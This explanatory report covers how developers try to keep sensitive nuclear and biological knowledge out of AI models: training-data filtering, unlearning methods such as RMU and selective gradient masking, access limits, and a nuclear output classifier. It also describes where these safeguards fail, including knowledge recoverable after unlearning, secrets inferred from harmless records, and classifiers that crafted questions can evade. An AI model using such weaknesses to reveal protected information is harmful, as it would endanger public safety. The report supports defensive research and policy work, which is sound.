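The classifier was supposed to keep harmless documents, but the full pipeline still removed many of them. These included an article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the Covid-19 pandemic, a news story about oil prices, a French translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring, and a programmer's question about how to protect software from copying. The researchers did not measure error rates on the actual training data, because that would have required labeling an enormous number of documents.

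A filter that does well in tests can also fail in use. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. They scored several classifiers on these documents using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A large language model following written instructions scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on examples scored 0.94.

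Yet when Chen and colleagues combined the two in a two-step filter, the model did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained without a filter. The smaller classifier worked better alone. They suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones. Similarly, a laboratory that tested its filter on modern, neatly written examples could find that it works less well than expected on notes from the 1950s.

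Filtering individual words does less damage to ordinary material than removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested both methods with medicine as the unwanted subject. Filtering words made the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, about as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering documents had the effect of cutting computing power to about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models.

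Word-level filtering still depends on accurate labels. The classifier was wrong about 11% of the time, and when the researchers deliberately added a few more errors, the filter became significantly less effective. They could compensate by removing more text and training larger models, but this somewhat reduced the models' ability in other subjects. They also warned that the trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

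To see how these errors add up, suppose an archive contains a million reports, of which 1,000 are sensitive. Another 20,000 are not sensitive but come from the same field and use many of the same words. The remaining 979,000 are about other subjects.

| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive reports removed | 980 | 800 |
| Sensitive reports missed | 20 | 200 |
| Ordinary reports removed from the same field | 10,000 | 2,000 |
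| Ordinary reports removed from other fields | 9,790 | 979 |
| Share of removed reports that are sensitive | 4.7% | 21% |

The strict filter wrongly removes only about 2% of ordinary reports overall, but it removes half of those in the sensitive field, which may be the field the developers want the model to learn. The lenient filter keeps 90% of the ordinary reports in that field but misses ten times as many sensitive reports as the strict one.

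People could check the removed reports and put the harmless ones back. Checking the 20,770 reports the strict filter removed would take one person about two years, at ten minutes each. Finding the 20 it missed would mean reading the other 979,230 reports, which would take more than 90 years.

Duplicates make a sensitive finding more likely to get through. If the finding appears in five reports, and the strict filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. For the lenient filter, it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Both chances would be lower if the reports shared much of their wording, because the filter would tend to catch or miss them together.

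### Why an archive is harder to filter

The term list in *Deep Ignorance* worked because proxy papers used certain words more often than other biology papers did. Many sensitive nuclear and materials records may have no such distinctive vocabulary. Whether a material's properties are classified can depend on the conditions of measurement, so a term list would not separate a classified report from an unclassified one if they used nearly the same words and differed mainly in their numbers.

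A classifier might learn the difference by training on protected records, but then the classifier itself could be secret. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents their filter removed, even though the subject was only a proxy. A list of everything a nuclear filter removed would be much more revealing, like the bibliography that reviewers withheld from the report on the Nth Country Experiment.

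Poor scans can also cause a keyword filter to miss sensitive reports. Suppose scanning software misreads 2% of letters at random. A 12-letter term then has a 0.98¹², or about 78%, chance of being scanned correctly. If a report contains two such terms, once each, and the filter requires both to flag it, the filter will miss the report about 38% of the time. A large language model may still learn from the same page, since it can often work out a garbled word from the words around it. Old reports may also use code names or abandoned terms that are missing from a modern list.

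A text filter cannot screen photographs, drawings or tables of simulation results unless someone has described them. Maiwald and colleagues could filter protein sequences, which contain no ordinary words, because a public database recorded which ones came from viruses. The historic nuclear archive often lacks adequate labels, so reviewers would have to create them before a similar filter could work.

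Sensitive combinations of documents are even harder to catch, because these filters judge each document separately. The cake order and the hall booking that together reveal the date of the director's party are both routine paperwork, so both would pass. A model trained on them might then connect them through out-of-context inference. Checking every pair of documents in an archive of a million would take about 500 billion comparisons, and would still miss secrets that can be inferred only from three documents or with a fact from outside the archive.

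Removing a whole field can break up some combinations by luck, if enough of the pieces belong to that field. But a filter for weapons physics would probably not remove purchase orders, visitor logs or environmental measurements. An agency could search for the pieces of a particular secret, but it would have to tell the people running the filter what the secret was. Those people would need security clearances, and they could protect only the secrets someone had thought to list.

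## Can sensitive knowledge be removed from a model's weights?

Even a strict filter misses some sensitive reports, and a model may train on them before anyone notices. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, selected knowledge. Researchers first worked on it mainly for privacy, because European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Officials later hoped it could also remove dangerous knowledge. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) listed unlearning as a way to stop models helping with biological and chemical weapons, with the caveat that it often fails to work robustly.

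### Why deleting the file is not enough

A model's weights don't store each report as a separate entry that an engineer could find and delete. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that engineers can treat a training dataset like a database, but not the model trained on it.

The only sure way to remove a report's influence is to take the report out of the dataset and retrain the model from scratch. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the documents, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. Researchers therefore define exact unlearning in terms of probability. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) requires the changed model's weights to have the same probability distribution as weights produced by the same training procedure without the data to be forgotten. A model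 can give the right responses to a list of test questions without meeting this standard.

Retraining a model without a report removes the report's influence, but not necessarily the knowledge in it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures. It could still generate something very like Mickey Mouse, because the training data included people's own photographs of the character. Similarly, a protected finding could survive retraining if another report in the training data repeats or implies it.

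Engineers can reduce the cost of retraining by dividing the data into shards, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. If an archive has 20 equal shards and a protected page turns up in one, they retrain only that shard's model, on a twentieth of the data. They have to plan this before training starts, and according to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), even partial retraining is prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Sharding would also limit what the models could learn. If the cake order is in one shard and the hall booking in another, no single model trains on both. That makes it harder to infer the date of the director's party, but also harder to make the scientific connections that the Genesis Mission is meant to find.

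### Forgetting some things and keeping the rest

Most unlearning methods adjust the existing model instead. Engineers assemble a "forget" set, which represents the unwanted knowledge, and a "retain" set, which represents everything else. They want the model to do worse on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set. The usual objective has two parts, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make their total as small as possible:

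*L* = *L*(forget) + *α* × *L*(retain)

The first part is small when the model does badly on the forget set, and the second is small when it still does well on the retain set. The number *α* sets how much importance the engineers give to avoiding damage. Some methods add a third part that penalises large changes to the model's weights.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the forget set, raising the −log *p* penalty instead of lowering it. The penalty has no upper limit, so the procedure can keep raising it indefinitely, even when the model is already unlikely to produce a word. For example, cutting a word's probability from 1% to 0.0001% raises the penalty from 4.6 to 13.8. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) explains that such changes also damage unrelated knowledge.

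A lower score on the forget set is not always better. On questions with four options, a model that never learned the subject should get about 25% right. A model that gets only 5% right is probably recognising the correct answers and avoiding them. The proper comparison is with a model trained without the forget set, but engineers rarely have one because the purpose of unlearning is to avoid training it.

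### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attempt to unlearn dangerous knowledge, introduced both a test for such knowledge and a method for removing it. The conference version of the test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Despite its name, it has no section on nuclear weapons or sensitive materials.

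The questions cover subjects close to the hazardous ones. Experts removed any questions they considered sensitive, and lawyers helped check the rest against export controls. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones.

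Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on a model's internal calculations. For every token it processes, each layer of a model produces a list of numbers that later layers use. Call this list *h* in the model being changed and *h*₀ in the original. RMU measures two squared distances at one chosen layer:

- on hazardous text, ‖*h* − *c* × *u*‖², where *u* is a fixed random direction and *c* is a scaling factor
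- on ordinary text, ‖*h* − *h*₀‖²

Reducing the first distance replaces useful numbers with noise, which later layers process poorly. Reducing the second keeps the calculations on ordinary text close to what they were. The researchers had to adjust only three layers.

In Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, which removed 84% of the model's lead over guessing. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The best of three earlier methods left biology accuracy at 43.8% and lowered the general knowledge score by about seven points. RMU worked about as well on two larger models.

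RMU also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, though the average did not show this. Li and colleagues had used Wikipedia articles as the retain set, because text on subjects closer to the forget set tended to teach the model the unwanted knowledge again. The method therefore had no examples showing where hazardous biology ends and ordinary virology begins. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, since they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. An agency would find it harder still to make a model forget one property of an alloy and keep the rest of metallurgy.

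According to Barez and colleagues, later tests found that much of the knowledge removed by such methods was recoverable.

### Hidden or removed?

Unlearning can make knowledge harder to retrieve without removing it, much as taking a book's card out of a library catalogue leaves the book on the shelf. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) warns that fine-tuning may change how a model retrieves knowledge without eliminating the knowledge itself. Barez and colleagues cite research that attributes a significant part of RMU's effect to noise that the changed model adds when it detects a hazardous subject. If so, part of what looked like forgetting was closer to interference than to removal of the knowledge.

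*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of unlearning. In behavioural suppression, the model stops giving the unwanted answers under ordinary conditions, although its weights may still hold the knowledge. At the intermediate level, the knowledge is weakened but not gone. In true forgetting, even someone with full access to the weights could not recover the knowledge, and no method has reliably achieved this in large language models.

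Suppression may be good enough when a model runs on a government server and users see only its answers. An administrator can add filters, watch for suspicious questions and withdraw the model if the suppression fails. Suppression is much less useful for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot control what people do with their copies.

Suppression can also create a security problem. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter usually has to contain information about what it blocks. A filter that blocks one protected measurement might reveal that measurement to anyone who examined the filter closely. A forget set made from protected records could also reveal them, so the engineers doing the unlearning would need security clearances and a secure place to work.

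### Confining a subject to removable weights

Selective gradient masking prepares for removal during the original training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of a model for the subject they wanted to remove, and divided the training text into three groups:

| Training text | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Only the reserved weights change |
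| Labelled as other subjects | The reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them |
| Not labelled | All the weights can change |

After training, the engineers set the reserved weights to zero, and most of what the model learned about the subject should go with them.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on biology by training a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general ability, the masked model was worse at predicting biology text than both filtered models. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the model with the stricter filter. Masking required the equivalent of about 5% or 6% more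 computing.

The method is attractive for an archive mainly because it tolerates missing labels. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the remaining weights had learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once training on the labelled stories had concentrated Spanish in the weights reserved for it, the unlabelled stories mostly changed those same weights. Leakage of Spanish into the other weights shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

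A model learns from everything an ordinary filter misses. Masking could help with a poorly labelled archive, because the model may route the missed reports to the reserved weights if they resemble the labelled ones. Spanish is easy to tell from English, and biology is fairly easy to tell from history. It is much less clear that a model would route a protected measurement to the reserved weights if the page looked like any other page of metallurgy.

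### Suppressing a subject during training

DETER, a more recent method, combines filtering with gradient ascent. Glarou and Jaggi chose medicine as the unwanted subject and removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered text, they used the most strongly medical of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

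Gradient ascent often badly damages a finished model, but here it did little general harm. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the ordinary training between gradient ascent steps preserves useful predictions on other subjects. Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, lost almost no performance on general text. It lost somewhat more knowledge of biology than under filtering alone, as might be expected because biology is so close to medicine.

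They then measured how much more medical text each model had to be trained on to match a model trained without a filter. Shilov and colleagues ran a similar test for biology.

| Method | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens | 0.15 million, when added to filtering |
| Filtering whole documents | 85 to 92 million | 0.10 million |
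| Filtering individual words | Not tested | 0.23 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | Not tested |
| DETER | Not tested | 2.09 million |

In the medical experiment, DETER raised the amount needed to more than 20 times that for filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters. In the biology experiment, masking lasted seven times as long as RMU but no longer than strict filtering. Its advantage over strict filtering is therefore that it handles bad labels better.

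The two columns can't be compared because the models, texts and filters all differed. Filtering alone lasted roughly 900 times as long in the biology experiment as in the medical one, so a multiple like "20 times" means little without the starting point. The 2.09 million tokens for DETER are about 0.01% of the original training text, or very roughly 3,000 printed pages. That is a small obstacle if a government has published millions of pages on the subject.

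### From broad subjects to scattered facts

Both methods remain unproven on models of the size people now use, which are much larger than the tested models of 1 billion and 254 million parameters. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model from only one random starting point, and Shilov and colleagues could not test dangerous abilities directly because their models were too weak. Both methods also must begin during the original training. The Genesis Mission plans to adapt commercial models, so their developers would have to use these methods before the Department of Energy received them.

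Biology and medicine are also poor stand-ins for a protected fact, because each is a large subject with its own vocabulary, while a sensitive nuclear or materials record may differ from a harmless one by a few numbers. Neither experiment tested whether a model could still work out a secret from scattered facts.

Researchers have begun to study this problem in unlearning after training. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning "superficial" if the model forgets a fact but keeps others that logically imply it. Deep unlearning requires that nobody can deduce the fact from what remains. Suppose a model has learned the date of the director's party, the cake order and the hall booking. If it forgets only the date, someone could still deduce it from the other two facts together. The model must also forget the cake order or the hall booking, preferably whichever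 does the least damage to its other knowledge.

This is Quist's keystone principle applied to weights, and it has the same weakness, since someone has to know which facts lead to the secret. A researcher can write down rules for deducing family relationships, such as that a mother's husband is usually the father, but nobody has a complete list of such rules for materials science. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that common unlearning tests do not check whether the removed fact can be reconstructed from related knowledge. Good scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that unlearning prevents the mosaic effect.

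General skill is harder still to remove. Barez and colleagues think unlearning is most promising for specific, identifiable pieces of data, and least promising for abilities that arise from many harmless pieces. Bogen and colleagues give the example of school chemistry, from which someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Removing all school chemistry would make the model much less useful.

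### A protected record found after training

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a commercial model on its archive, and a year later a reviewer discovers that the 1987 report on rusty pipes contains a protected paragraph. The laboratory would first have to suspend access to the model and find every copy of the paragraph. Xu and colleagues list search indexes, temporary caches and the stored memories of AI agents as places where information can remain after engineers change a model. The Genesis platform may also store the model's responses for later training, so the paragraph could return in the next version unless someone checked those responses too.

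The laboratory's options depend on when the report entered the training data. If the laboratory used it only for fine-tuning, it can go back to the commercial model and repeat the fine-tuning without the report. This removes the report's influence completely at a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch. If the report was already on the public web, the company may have used it in the original training, in which case going back to the commercial model would not help.

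Good records of the training process would greatly reduce the retraining needed. Engineers routinely save copies of a model during training. If the report first appeared 90% of the way through and they have a copy from just before that, they need to repeat only the last tenth. A laboratory could therefore train on the least thoroughly reviewed documents last. It could also fine-tune a separate adapter on each collection. Adapters are small sets of added weights that leave the original model unchanged, so the laboratory could discard the affected one and keep the others. Nobody seems to have tested such a plan on a government archive, and a model with separate adapters might be worse at connecting facts from different collections.

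The laboratory would also want to know whether the model had learned the paragraph. Cleared testers could compare its answers with those of a version trained without the report. If neither version gave the protected fact, that would be reassuring, but a different question might still bring it out. If both gave it, the report was not the only source, and removing the report would not solve the problem.

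Where retraining would take months, unlearning and an output filter could serve as a temporary measure. A single known paragraph is a better target for unlearning than a whole subject. But if errors are as common as in the Kyl-Lott audits, reviewers of a large archive would probably keep finding protected pages for many years, and Barez and colleagues warn that repeated unlearning gradually degrades a model. If each round lowered the model's general knowledge score by one point, as RMU did for Zephyr-7B, and the losses added up, ten rounds would lower it by ten points. It would be better to wait until reviewers have found several protected pages and then retrain once, with filters in place in the meantime.

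Before restoring access, the laboratory would need a standard for judging whether the removal had worked. Xu and colleagues propose setting three limits in advance: how much of the targeted knowledge may remain, how much useful ability the model must keep, and how much its other behaviour may change. The model must meet all three for every route by which the information could come out, and again after later updates. A missing test leaves a gap in the evidence and can't count as a pass. For a serious secret, a laboratory might reasonably decide that no test was good enough and destroy the model.

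Destroying the model works only if the laboratory holds every copy. If a company or a member of the public has one, whether the government could make them delete it depends partly on the legal status of the weights.

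## Who should have access to archive-trained models?

Limiting access doesn't change what a model has learned, but a laboratory that keeps the only copy can still retrain, withdraw or destroy it.

An agency can limit access in five main ways, and it could combine several of them. Their effects depend on whether the danger comes from a protected record that reviewers missed, from individually harmless records that together reveal something sensitive, or from the model's general skill in a sensitive science.

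| Limit on access | Missed record | Combined records | General skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed network | Only cleared staff can extract it | Only cleared staff can make the inference | Outsiders cannot use the model |
| Vetted users | Fewer people can try, and logs show who did | Logs may show someone collecting the pieces | Keeps out people without a good reason |
| Retrieval with permission checks | An administrator can delete the record | The system can withhold one of the pieces | No effect |
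| Output classifier | Works if the answer looks sensitive | Works if the answer looks sensitive | Blocks openly dangerous requests |
| Withheld weights | The owner can retrain the model | The owner can add filters later | The owner can end access |

### Training on secrets in a closed network

Closed networks keep classified work off the public internet, and commercial AI is now common on them. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Defense Department signed agreements in May 2026 with seven companies to run their models on its classified networks. In July, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a project to run a commercial AI cloud inside data centres accredited for secret work.

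Models on these networks could previously read classified data but not train on it. In March, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on such data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the details, which came from a US defence official. Training would take place on a copy of a model in an accredited data centre. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon would first try the method on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

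A closed network keeps secrets from the public, but if the whole department shares one model, people may get information from it that they are not cleared to see. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised this problem in comments reported by Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. In the example of the director's surprise party, a clerk who is allowed to read only the canteen's order book could learn the date by asking the model.

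The department could train a separate model for each group of users, but the number of models would grow quickly with the number of collections. If people can be cleared for any combination of five collections, the department would need up to 31 models (2⁵ − 1). It could instead train a single model and limit access to people cleared for all five collections, but this would exclude many of the people the model was meant to help.

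Restricted systems can also be much less useful. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's estimate that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents. The estimate concerned a military platform for unclassified work.

Relying on commercial suppliers also carries risks. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic because the company wanted its contract to prohibit using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. By September, more than six months later, the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models. Emil Michael, the official in charge of research and engineering, said relying on a single model had been a mistake.

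### Rules written for records

In *The Collection Fallacy*, a 2026 article in a national security law journal, Feldman argued that US intelligence law does not fit foundation models. Executive Order 12333 and the guidelines under it control how agencies collect, keep and share information about Americans. These rules assume that information comes in separate records that an official can find, label and delete.

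In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim guidance on applying these rules to AI. An agency that buys a commercial model does not thereby "collect" its training data, provided that the agency cannot get at the data in its original form. But an agency that fine-tunes a model on its own protected data must follow the usual rules for that data. Feldman used the Defense Department's guidelines to show what this could mean:

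- **Keeping information.** The department may keep unevaluated information about Americans for up to five years. If one training document has to be deleted, the agency may have to discard the whole model.
- **Sharing it.** Recipients need a reason to see the information. Each user of the model might therefore need permission to see all the training data, even if the model never reproduces any of it.
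- **Searching it.** Staff must justify searches in writing. The guidance suggests that the same rules may apply to every prompt.

Feldman expected cautious agencies to give up on training their own models and buy commercial ones they cannot inspect. He proposed exempting models that pass tests for memorisation and filter personal details from their answers. More generally, he wanted the rules to depend on what users can see, not on what influenced the weights.

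The diagnosis applies to laboratory archives too, because the rules on nuclear secrets also assume documents that someone can mark and lock away. The remedy applies less well, because software can recognise many names and addresses, but a protected measurement may look like any other number. The sharing rule, which Feldman considered unworkable, is sensible for weapons secrets because it would prevent the leak between colleagues that Mehta described.

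Retrieval fits the existing rules better than training does because the documents stay outside the model and the system can check each user's permissions. The check has to come before the search. If the model reads everything and is then relied on to withhold restricted information, a cleverly worded question may extract it.

Feldman noted that retrieval is slower, needs a well-maintained database and may not perform as well as a model fine-tuned for the job. Permissions also depend on how well an archive's records are labelled, and many of the historic nuclear records lack adequate labels. Setting permissions for each collection separately does not stop a user from combining information across collections, since someone allowed to read both the order book and the hall schedule can still work out the date of the party.

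### A classifier for nuclear conversations

An output classifier checks what passes between users and a model. In 2025 Anthropic described how it had built its nuclear classifier with the NNSA. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate worrying questions about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build the classifier.

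The NNSA and Anthropic tested the classifier on invented prompts, because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

These figures imply that the test contained few harmless prompts. All the errors were missed weapons prompts, which made up 5.2% of the weapons prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts were about weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, only about 81 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless conversations would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 81. The test therefore cannot rule out a false alarm rate of a few per cent,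 which would matter a great deal in real use, where nearly all conversations are harmless.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no error rates for real conversations.

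For an archive-trained model, a classifier like this would help most against people who openly ask about weapons. It would probably do less to protect a single sensitive fact about a material, because a question about that fact could look like ordinary metallurgy. The NNSA is also unlikely to include the facts it most wants to protect in a list it can share with a company.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects to AI companies having sensitive nuclear data at all. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) is mainly about plans to use AI in licensing nuclear plants, but it also criticises OpenAI's partnership with the national laboratories. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies lack the expertise to decide what is secret or to manage its misuse. Civil and military nuclear knowledge overlap so much that even data for a power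 plant licence could help a weapons programme. A model trained on such data would store some of it in its weights, and users might extract it. They also argue that attackers can always find a way round a model's safeguards.

The objection to company access applies less clearly to the classifier, because the NNSA chose what to put on the list and did its red teaming in a secure environment. It applies more strongly to fine-tuning a company's model on unreleased laboratory records in the company's own cloud. The argument does show that an agency should not rely on a classifier alone, but a classifier can still help because failed attempts to get past it take time and may alert the people monitoring the system.

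### Five levels for biological data

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) proposed controlling the most dangerous biological data before developers can train AI models on it. They suggested five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what each type of data might enable a model to do.

| Level | Data, in broad terms | Who gets access | Examples of security |
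|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access | Logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities | Hardware keys and hidden marks that trace leaks |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular purpose | A secure research environment |
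| 4 | Changes that could make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Users who pass screening in advance | A secure environment with further identity checks |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and staff check the results before releasing them. If someone trains a model on the most hazardous data, the model's raw weights have to stay in that environment. Health researchers already analyse patient records this way, though not in large AI training runs.

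The proposal tries to avoid some of the faults of earlier research rules. An independent board would write clear definitions so that local committees would have little to interpret. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would cover private laboratories as well as those with government grants.

Pannu, a co-author, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*) that "legitimate researchers should have access" but that nobody should post such data where downloads are untraceable. Controlling the data might also make it safer to publish a model's weights, because anyone trying to restore what the developer filtered out would need that data.

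The levels would apply only to newly created data, so they could cover datasets that the Genesis Mission produces but not decades of existing biological records. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a separate proposal from the biosecurity group NTI|bio to limit access to AI tools according to their risk. That could cover a model trained on older records.

The levels may also restrict the wrong data. They are based on the assumption that a model needs measurements of a virus's traits to learn about those traits. Yet Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will spread or survive. If that works more generally, the highest levels would restrict data that models don't need, and the proposal would have to be revised. The researchers call for experiments that train models with and without particular datasets.

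### Would the levels have slowed the response to COVID-19?

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, applies the proposal to the events of early 2020. Scientists published the first genome of the new virus on 10 January. Within weeks, and before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to design vaccines.

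Much of that work might have fallen under level 3 or 4. The genome itself would probably have been at level 1, which covers sequences of viruses that infect complex organisms. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes lifting restrictions during an outbreak, but an expert panel would have had to decide to do so before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

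The blog post supports the proposal overall and does not estimate the delay. Approved scientists could have kept working with restricted data, so the harm would have come from waiting for permission and from excluding people who had not yet applied. In a pandemic, even a short delay to a vaccine could lead to many additional deaths. An exemption that started automatically when a new virus began spreading would be faster than a panel, but officials could not get the data back if the exemption turned out to be a mistake.

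### Could a model's weights be Restricted Data?

The law may already limit who can have a model with nuclear knowledge. Zhang and Henderson argued that a model's answers could be Restricted Data, and that its weights might be too unless effective filters prevented the model from revealing the information.

This would make a model's legal status depend on how well its filters work. If someone found a way past a filter, weights that had been lawful to hold might become secret without having changed. Zhang and Henderson also considered whether only the weights responsible for the nuclear information would be secret. That would be hard to apply, since engineers usually cannot identify the weights that hold a particular fact.

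Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is "about to" break the law. The Act's criminal penalties for sharing Restricted Data require an intent to injure the United States or a reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Most developers have no such intent, so a prosecution would probably depend on what they had reason to believe.

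In the hydrogen bomb article case, Judge Warren seemed to take that belief for granted once he found that publication could cause harm. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could do the same with AI developers, particularly those that have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their models. This creates a bad incentive, because a company might be better off legally if it had said less about the dangers.

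No court seems to have ruled on any of this. Since only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated nuclear information, one of them might have to act before a company's model counted as secret in practice. It is also unclear how the law would treat people who had already downloaded the weights. They could be holding Restricted Data that they had no right to possess, and there could be too many of them for the government to pursue.

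Zhang and Henderson think that federal law may bar states from regulating nuclear information, which could have blocked part of a 2024 California bill on harm from advanced AI. They want the federal government to set clear thresholds and explain how developers should test their models before release. Large companies can consult officials privately, but small ones may not know whom to ask. A company that trained a biological model on public records would face few of these legal questions.

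### What restriction costs

Restricting a model would hinder science, because researchers outside the approved group could not use it, check its results or adapt it to their own work. Those researchers might be the most likely to notice its mistakes. Secure environments with enough computing power to train AI are expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform for small laboratories. Without such help, access rules would favour large institutions and the companies that already work with the government.

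Restriction also makes it harder for the public to find out what the government is doing. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue to get records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. An agency that restricts a model for good reasons could also use the restriction to hide errors or unpopular work. Some secure health research systems reduce this problem by publishing a log of every program that researchers run on the real data. A laboratory could publish a similar log for an unclassified model, leaving out the sensitive details.

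The main argument for restriction is that an agency can widen access later but cannot withdraw weights that people have downloaded. That doesn't justify keeping every model closed. Suppose that keeping a model closed for a year of testing loses 10 units of scientific benefit, that there is a 1% chance the model could reveal something seriously harmful, and that testing would find half of such problems. The year of testing is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed 10/(0.01 × 0.5), or 2,000 units. Harm from a model trained on reports about pipe corrosion would not come close to that, but harm from one trained on newly digitised nuclear records might, though nobody has good estimates of its likelihood or size.

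Restricting a model also achieves less if its training records are already public, because anyone can give those records to another model. Zhang and Henderson question whether controlling information is the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest paying more attention to the steps between having the knowledge and doing harm with it. That would work better for nuclear weapons, which need plutonium or enriched uranium, than for biological weapons, so the case for restricting data and models is stronger in biology.

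A laboratory can keep a model's weights private and still let people use it through cloud services, which the budget act already calls for. The laboratory could begin with a small group of vetted users, test the model and then admit more people. It would have to set dates for reviewing the restrictions, since officials who face blame for a leak but not for a missed discovery have little reason to lift them.
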